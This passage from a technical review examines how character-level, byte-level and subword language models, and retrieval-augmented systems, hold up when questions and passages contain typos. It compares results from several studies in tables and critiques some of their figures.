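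CharBERT's small lead over always abstaining doesn't show whether it had stopped finding answers. It could reach 56.3 by abstaining on every unanswerable question and scoring 12.5 on the answerable ones, or by scoring 60 on the answerable questions and wrongly answering nearly half of the unanswerable ones. Ma and colleagues don't report scores for the two groups separately, so the table shows only the net benefit of answering over abstaining.

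### Characters or noise training

On QNLI, the typos lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.7 to 63.4, CharBERT's from 91.7 to 80.1, and the word recogniser's from 84.0 to 76.1. Ma and colleagues removed parts of CharBERT one at a time to find out which mattered.

| Version | SQuAD 2.0 F1, clean | QNLI, clean | QNLI, with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharBERT | 78.6 | 91.7 | 80.1 |
| Without the GRU | 77.7 | 90.8 | 76.9 |
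| Without the exchange between channels | 76.8 | 90.9 | 77.7 |
| Without restoring misspelled words in pretraining | 78.3 | 91.4 | 68.3 |
| AdvBERT | 77.4 | 90.7 | 75.8 |
| BERT | 76.3 | 90.7 | 63.4 |

(AdvBERT's clean F1 on SQuAD 2.0 is 77.4 here but 76.6 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

On QNLI with typos, CharBERT scored 16.7 points higher than BERT. AdvBERT, which has no character input, scored 12.4 points higher than BERT, while a model with the character channel but not the restoration task scored only 4.9 points higher. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from pretraining on misspelled words, with a smaller amount from reading characters.

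The proportions look different on SQuAD 2.0, where AdvBERT beat BERT by 2.3 points on questions with typos and CharBERT beat BERT by 6.2. Reading characters may matter more when a system has to find a span. But BERT's score was already at the level of always abstaining, which may hide how much the noise training helped. The paper has no ablation on misspelled SQuAD questions that could settle this.

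The test also favours models trained on noise, because CharBERT's pretraining included three of the test's four kinds of typo. In *NoiseQA*, training on generated typos helped far more with typos from the same program than with human ones, so CharBERT's gains may also be smaller on human typos.

### More robust, with less stable vectors

One might expect a robust model to give a misspelled word nearly the same vector as the correct one. Ma and colleagues tested this on CoNLL-2003, the news text in which they had counted changed tokens. They defined sensitivity as

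$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1 - \cos\big(h(t_i),\, h(t_i')\big)}{2}$$

where *h(t<sub>i</sub>)* is the final vector of word *i* and *h(t<sub>i</sub>′)* is its vector in the misspelled text. A value of 0 means that the vectors keep exactly the same direction. Sensitivity was 0.041 for AdvBERT, 0.061 for BERT and 0.099 for CharBERT, so the vectors of the most robust model moved the most.

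The difference came from the misspelled words, since BERT and CharBERT had similar sensitivity for correctly spelled words in the same sentences. Ma and colleagues suggest that the restoration task teaches CharBERT to represent misspelled words differently from correctly spelled ones, while AdvBERT treats all words alike. A word's vector can change a lot and still contain the information the next step needs to identify the word.

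Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result weakens the case for using vector similarity to measure damage. Li and colleagues found that misspelling a word moved its BERT vector far from the original, but that distance alone doesn't show how much of the word's meaning was lost.

### One vector per word

El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020), in *CharacterBERT*, removed WordPiece from BERT's input altogether. Their model builds one vector for each whole word:

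1. Split the word into characters, up to a maximum of 50, and look up a 16-number vector for each.
2. Run filters over the characters that look at one to seven neighbours at a time.
3. For each filter, keep only its strongest response anywhere in the word.
4. Combine these responses into a vector of 768 numbers, the size that BERT uses.

The rest of the network is the same as BERT's. A typo inside a word changes only the filter responses computed from the affected letters, and the word still takes up one position. In BERT, the same typo can replace one token with three.

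El Boukkouri and colleagues tested robustness on MedNLI, a task in which a model reads two sentences from a medical setting and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They misspelled words at random by removing, adding, replacing or swapping characters. On clean text, CharacterBERT was less than one point ahead of a BERT model with the same medical pretraining. With typos in 40% of the words, its lead grew to about 5 points. Both models improved when the training data also contained typos, and CharacterBERT stayed ahead.

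MedNLI is a classification task with three labels, so it doesn't test whether CharacterBERT can find where an answer starts and ends in a passage. It does involve comparing two texts, which is part of what makes question answering sensitive to typos.

The model took 55 hours to pretrain, compared with 26.5 for BERT on the same hardware. Much of the extra time went into predicting hidden words from a list of 100,000. Fine-tuning was on average 19% slower than for BERT, but the finished model ran slightly faster.

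### Doing without words and pieces

Other models read a plain sequence of characters or bytes. A byte is the unit computers use to store text, and an unaccented English letter takes up one. These models need no vocabulary of words, but their input is much longer. *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of 4.1 bytes per subword token in its multilingual training text. Attention compares every position with every other, so an input 4.1 times as long requires about 17 times as many comparisons.

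*CANINE* (Clark, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) reduces this computation by shortening the sequence inside the model. The model turns each character's Unicode number into a vector, and one layer lets characters exchange information within blocks of 128. A convolution then reduces every four positions to one, so 2,048 characters become 512 positions, the length that BERT handles. Twelve ordinary layers then process these positions. To select an answer, the model copies each result back to its four characters, joins it with their earlier vectors and applies a final layer, so an answer can start or end at any character.

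In pretraining, CANINE processed about 6,400 examples a second, compared with 9,000 for multilingual BERT and 900 for a version of CANINE without the shortening. On TyDi QA, a set of questions in 11 languages, CANINE's F1 for finding the exact answer was 52.5, compared with 51.3 for multilingual BERT. A version of CANINE that also used short strings of characters scored 57.0.

These scores are for clean text, but one example shows how reading characters can help a model match a question with a passage. A Kiswahili question about who owns Chelsea contains "milikiwa" ("owned"), while the passage has the longer form "ikimilikiwa". Multilingual BERT splits the two words into different pieces, which hides the letters they share. CANINE chose the right passage and BERT did not. A typo in the question can hide a match in the same way.

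CANINE may be vulnerable to typos that add or drop a letter. It groups characters in fours from the start of the text, so these typos shift the grouping of everything after them, though the first layer may compensate. Typos that swap or replace letters don't shift the grouping.

ByT5 doesn't shorten its input. Its encoder reads the text and a smaller decoder writes the answer byte by byte, so it isn't limited to copying a span. Xue and colleagues found that ByT5 was 6.4 to 9.5 times slower than mT5, a subword model of the same size, at labelling pairs of sentences, where the input is long and the output short. Extractive question answering also has long inputs and short outputs, so the slowdown would probably be similar.

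### Scores on questions with noise

Xue and colleagues tested mT5 and ByT5 on a simpler version of TyDi QA with noise in the questions and passages. They also added the noise to the training data. The reference answers kept their correct spelling, so a model often had to find a misspelled answer and correct its spelling. On clean text, mT5 scored an F1 of 85.3 and ByT5 scored 87.7.

| Noise | Loss in F1, mT5 | Loss in F1, ByT5 |
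|---|---|---|
| 10% of characters dropped | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| 20% of characters repeated one to three times | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| Capitals with spaces between them | 27.7 | 4.8 |
| All capitals | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Random capitals | 14.3 | 0.2 |

ByT5's performance fell less in every test, but its advantage was smallest for dropped characters, the noise most like an ordinary typo. Dropping 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>), and no encoding can recover a missing letter. ByT5's large advantage on text with altered capitalization matters little for uncased BERT, which ignores case.

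In *Bi-Phone*, Gupta, Sai and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a user misspelling a question. They trained both models on clean text, then misspelled about 30% of the words in the questions and left the passages unchanged. The misspellings imitate how Hindi and Bengali speakers might spell English by sound, as in "is it pasebal for someone to die of lafter". BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, MultiRC asks which of several answers are right, and ReCoRD asks for a name missing from a sentence about a news article.

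| Task | mT5, clean → misspelled | ByT5, clean → misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 78.1 → 68.8 | 79.2 → 74.0 |
| MultiRC (F1) | 73.0 → 70.4 | 70.1 → 72.7 |
| ReCoRD (F1) | 68.3 → 59.5 | 72.8 → 68.2 |

On BoolQ and ReCoRD, ByT5 lost a little over half as many points as mT5. On MultiRC, ByT5 scored higher with the misspellings than without them, which suggests that differences of two or three points there may be due to chance. ReCoRD is the most like SQuAD because its answers are names from the passage.

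A spelling corrector lowered ByT5's F1 on ReCoRD from 68.2 to 64.3, even though Gupta and colleagues marked the misspelled words for the corrector. It raised mT5's score by 1.9 points. The corrector often replaced a misspelling with a word further from the original, which harmed ByT5 because it could already partly interpret the misspelling. Training ByT5 to predict how words sound raised its F1 to 70.9 without any misspelled training text.

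### Cheaper byte models

Newer designs aim to keep the benefits of bytes with less computation. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) groups bytes into patches of varying length. Patches are shorter where the next byte is harder to predict, so the model uses more computation on the difficult parts. With up to 8 billion parameters, this design matched the performance of subword models.

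However, grouping bytes can lower scores on spelling tasks. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models that differ in how many layers work on bytes and how many on words. They tested the models on CUTE, a set of spelling tasks such as inserting a letter into a word, and found that attention between individual bytes mattered most. Among their larger models, one that worked on bytes throughout scored 76.6 on average, and the design closest to the Byte Latent Transformer scored 54.9. A subword model scored 39.7 but ran 3.6 times as fast as the all-byte model.

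Another option is to convert an existing model from subwords to bytes, and *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model converted this way. The model's average score on a set of Chinese character tasks rose from 54.4 to 64.0 when it answered directly, but only from 87.8 to 89.1 when it could reason first. Its output was two to four times as long as the original's. Character tasks require a model to manipulate spelling, while answering a misspelled question only requires recognising the intended word, so neither study shows how much bytes help with typos.

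### Whether reading characters is enough

In tests by Ravichander and colleagues, BiDAF and BiDAF-ELMo were not clearly more robust than BERT, even though both read characters and BiDAF-ELMo uses the same kind of character filters as CharacterBERT. But the two BiDAF models are older and differ from BERT in many other ways.

Comparisons of more similar models give conflicting results on how much reading characters helps without noise training. *MANTa* (2022) introduced a model that learns how to group bytes and compared it with ByT5, another byte model, and T5, a subword model. All three performed similarly on noise they hadn't seen in training. When the training data contained the same noise, the two byte models adapted well and T5 did not. These results suggest that bytes mainly make it easier to learn from misspelled text.

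Other tests found a benefit even without such training. When Xue and colleagues dropped characters only from the test data of a sentence-pair task, mT5 lost 18.3 points and ByT5 lost 11.4. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that several byte models trained on clean text withstood noise better than a subword model on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending for a text. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) used similar noise on the same benchmark, but its three models averaged 27.7% to 29.0%. Guessing among the four endings gives 25%, so these scores reveal little about robustness.

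The best-controlled comparison is *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), which trained 14 generative models that differ only in their tokenizers and tested them on misspelled versions of easy multiple-choice questions. The table shows relative losses in accuracy on English text for three of the models.

| Tokenizer | Typos and similar noise | Spelling and grammar errors |
|---|---|---|
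| ByT5's bytes | 14% | 4% |
| Multilingual BERT's WordPiece | 18% | 11% |
| TokenMonster | 10% | 8% |
| Average of all 14 | 15% | 11% |

Bytes did better than WordPiece on both kinds of error, but they were close to average on typos. TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer, did best on typos. Unlike WordPiece, it looks ahead before choosing a piece, and its design limits the number of ways it can split the same word. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains its robustness. The main set has only 40 original questions, so small differences between tokenizers are uncertain. Still, a better way of splitting words may provide much of the robustness of bytes without making the input four times as long.

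## Typos in generative models and in systems that retrieve their passages

Generative models, which write an answer instead of selecting a span, also lose accuracy when their input contains typos. When typos affect about a tenth of the text, average losses range from about two to seven points. Typos do more harm in systems that must search for a passage before answering, because a misspelled question can make the search return the wrong text.

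### Writing an answer instead of selecting one

A generative model writes its answer instead of scoring start and end positions in the passage, so typos can't shift those scores. Many tests also count a response as correct if it contains the reference answer. If the reference is "gravity", they mark "under gravity" correct, while SQuAD would give it an EM of 0. Under this scoring, part of the EM loss that Sun and colleagues found would disappear even if typos affected the model just as much.

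Generative models, except byte-level ones, still split words into pieces as BERT does, but their training data usually contains far more misspelled text. BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, while newer models are trained on large parts of the web, including forum posts and comments. Generative models can also answer many questions from what they learned in training, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model correctly interpreted a misspelled passage.

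### Which tests involve reading

Three studies measured how typos affect open-weight models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in up to 12 languages. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 models in English, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested 11 in Japanese.

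Only two of the datasets require a model to read a passage, and neither uses spans of the passage as answers, so the scores cannot be compared with those on SQuAD.

| Dataset | Study | Task | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Zhao and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions about a text | Yes |
| MuSR | Kodavali and Singh | Reasoning about a story | Yes |
| MMLU and versions of it | All three | Exam questions in many subjects | No |
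| GPQA | Kodavali and Singh | Graduate-level science questions | No |
| MGSM | Zhao and colleagues | School mathematics problems | No |
| XNLI | Zhao and colleagues | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | No |
| JCommonsenseQA, JamC-QA | Mibayashi and Ohshima | Common sense and knowledge of Japan | No |

### Typos from many keyboards

Zhao and colleagues wrote a program, MulTypo, that imitates typing errors on the keyboard of each language:

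1. Multiply the number of words in the text by the chosen typo rate to get the number of typos.
2. Pick a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because longer words attract more typos.
3. Pick a letter in the word, never the first and more often one near the end.
4. Delete the letter, replace it with a neighbour from the same row, add a neighbour after it, or swap it with the next letter. Swaps are allowed only between letters typed with different hands.
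5. Halve the word's chance of being picked again, and repeat until there are enough typos.

MulTypo does not change numbers, whether they are written as digits or words. English speakers judged an average of 10 out of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 from a program that did not account for keyboard layout.

Zhao and colleagues tested versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. On Belebele, they added typos to the passage, the question and the answer options. Averaged over all languages, the Qwen models scored just over 50% on clean text and about 45% at a typo rate of 10%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the Qwen models lost roughly a fifth of their lead over guessing.

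Typos lowered scores most on mathematics problems. The Qwen models fell from about 40% to about 27% on these problems at a typo rate of 70%, while their XNLI scores hardly changed at a rate of 10%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than simple classification.

The source of the typos also mattered. At a typo rate of 70%, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 61.9% on Belebele across four languages with MulTypo's errors, 56.2% with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout, and 52.7% with misspellings collected from Wikipedia's edit history. On mathematics problems, the scores were 38.8%, 12.0% and 16.4%, respectively. Zhao and colleagues argue that realistic typos may be easier because models have seen them in pretraining, but the Wikipedia misspellings were real too. That collection also includes edits that replace one word with another,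 which may explain why it lowered scores so much. If the two methods other than MulTypo altered numbers, that would explain part of the gap in mathematics.

### Larger models and more examples

The next table shows how much each family's instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following instructions, lost at a typo rate of 10%. The relative losses come from the study, and the losses in points are calculated from them.

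| Family | Smallest model | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo 2 | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen3 | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost a smaller share of their clean scores to typos. This is because their clean scores were higher; the largest models lost about as many points as the smallest, or more. Small models that score close to chance also have fewer points to lose, so neither measure shows how much size helps.

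Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the scores of the Gemma and Qwen models, but the gap between their scores on clean and misspelled text stayed nearly the same. This is surprising because the examples contained both typos and the correct answers. Instruction tuning also raised scores without making the models more robust.

These averages probably overstate the problem in English. At a rate of 10%, Qwen lost 5.6% of its clean-text score in English and OLMo lost 3.0%, while Gemma scored 2.0% higher than on clean text. In Bengali, Qwen lost 17.5%.

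### Exam questions and stories in LANTERN

Kodavali and Singh misspelled 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question and left the answer options intact. In MuSR, they altered the story. The table shows accuracy for five of the models on clean text and on text with half of the words misspelled.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 61.8 → 58.3 | 32.8 → 31.0 | 40.2 → 37.2 |
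| Mistral 7B Instruct | 59.6 → 53.9 | 31.7 → 29.7 | 47.2 → 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68.0 → 60.9 | 34.4 → 32.8 | 40.1 → 36.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 68.7 → 58.1 | 33.5 → 28.4 | 43.5 → 42.7 |
| Phi-4 | 76.9 → 70.1 | 41.3 → 38.8 | 50.1 → 40.3 |

Across all 12 models, MMLU scores fell by an average of 1.6 points when 10% of the words had typos and 6.1 points when 50% did. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell the most. Kodavali and Singh suggest that it had seen few typos because its training relied on synthetic text and filtered web pages. This fits the idea that misspelled pretraining text makes models more robust, but they didn't test it directly.

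Typos had no consistent effect on GPQA scores, which Kodavali and Singh attribute to the difficulty of the questions. A simpler explanation is that seven of the 12 models scored below 30% on clean questions, where guessing scores 25%, so typos could hardly lower their scores.

Of these tests, MuSR comes closest to measuring how well a model reads a passage. Phi-4 scored highest on clean text and dropped the most, from 50.1% to 44.8% with typos in only 10% of the words. The other models' scores changed much less, and some rose slightly. Some questions offer only two or three answers, so a model can score fairly well by guessing, even if it doesn't understand the story.

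One result in LANTERN is almost certainly an error. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, Gemma 2 2B scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% with typos in 10% of the words. The clean score is below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that something went wrong in the clean test. Kodavali and Singh nevertheless count this model among the most robust.

### Typing errors in Japanese

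People often type Japanese in Latin letters, which software converts into Japanese characters, so one wrong key can change much more than one character. For example, typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" ("participation") produces a meaningless string.

Mibayashi and Ohshima imitated typing errors in 384 multiple-choice questions, altering 10% of the eligible characters or words. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 60.9% to 56.2% when two keys were swapped and to 54.2% when a key was replaced. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 70.8% to 64.3% and 61.5%, respectively.

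Replacing a word with another that sounds the same lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points. But the program could make this error only in questions containing a word from a prepared list, so it may have left many questions unchanged.

### How much a correct passage helps

Tests that give the model no passage may exaggerate how much typos harm reading. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same misspelled questions with and without the correct passages. A response counted as correct if it contained the answer.

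Keyboard typos in 10% or 25% of the words greatly reduced accuracy when the models had to answer from memory. The models regained most of that accuracy when given the correct passages, especially at the 10% rate. A clean passage can help them, as it can help BERT, by supplying the correct spellings, but only if the system finds the right passage.

### When the search returns the wrong text

SQuAD supplies the passage with each question. In many real systems, a program called a retriever first has to find it among millions of others. A common design, the dual encoder, uses one BERT model to turn the question *q* into a vector and another to turn each passage *p* into a vector. It then ranks the passages by

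$$\text{score}(q,p) = E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(p)$$

and passes the top few to a reader, the model that answers the question. The retriever computes the question's vector without looking at any passage. If the question contains "precipitatoin", the correct spelling in the passage can't help the retriever interpret it, as it can when BERT reads both texts together.

*Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* tested this design on 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, with Wikipedia as the search collection. A program misspelled each word with a 20% probability, which averaged about 1.8 misspelled words per question. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of the top passages contained the answer.

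| Questions | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.3 | 78.2 | 85.4 |
| Typos in random words | 49.5 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
| Typos in phrases shared with the right passage | 38.9 | 53.4 | 68.0 |
| Typos in random words, after training on typos | 62.1 | 74.9 | 83.3 |

With typos in random words, an extractive reader that receives only the top five passages can answer at most 49.5% of the questions, however robust it is. Retrieving 100 passages raises the limit to 76.1% but gives the reader far more text to search.

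Typos did the most harm in phrases that the question shared with the right passage. This supports the idea that a typo hurts by breaking a match between the two texts. But the study also found that typos do more harm in words that were rare in the training questions, and the shared phrases are often names, so the two effects are hard to separate.

As in *NoiseQA*, keeping a misspelled word gave better results than deleting it, at least when the word was important to the question.

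The training in the last row taught the retriever both to find the right passages for misspelled questions and to give each misspelled question a vector close to that of the original. This recovered about 70% of the drop in the top-five score without lowering the score on clean questions. But the same program generated the typos for training and testing, so the gain on human typos may be smaller.

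### Retrieval and reading together

An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* describes such methods as more robust to typos than those that compare vectors, but its figures only partly support this. It measures recall as the share of relevant passages that appear in the top five. On a set of Google questions, typos in 25% of the words lowered recall from 64.6% to 34.4% for BGE, a vector-based retriever, and from 35.9% to 17.1% for BM25. BM25 lost fewer points but a larger share of its recall without typos, 52% compared with 47%. On biomedical questions, BM25 lost more by both measures.

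The complete systems' accuracy on the Google questions closely followed the retriever's accuracy and depended little on how well the models handled typos when they had the correct passages.

*QE-RAG*, the benchmark on which correcting the questions often backfired, allows an estimate of the total damage. Zhang and colleagues misspelled only 20% or 40% of the questions. If Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B kept their scores on the rest, the fall in their average F1 means that the average loss on a misspelled question was

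$$\frac{41.8 - 38.0}{0.2} = 19.0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{41.8 - 34.4}{0.4} = 18.5$$

The two estimates nearly agree, and they amount to almost half of the clean score. In *NoiseQA*, where BERT always had the right passage, it lost only about 5.5 points on retyped questions that contained errors. The questions and error rates differ, so the comparison is rough.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the two steps separately. The models answered better when given a misspelled question with the passages retrieved for the correct one, and also when given the correct question with the passages retrieved for the misspelled one. The typos therefore harmed both the search and the reading.

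Newer and larger models remain vulnerable to typos. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) tested systems in which the model decides whether it needs to search. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, spelling errors lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6% on questions that require combining several facts.

Retrieved text can also contain errors. *RAGStress* (2026) tests five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on exam questions with damaged passages, without warning them that the text may be wrong. One kind of damage is a typo in a number. Changing 1940 to 1904 is harder to notice than misspelling "gravity" as "gravtiy", because 1904 is also a valid date, and a model that trusts the passage may repeat the error.
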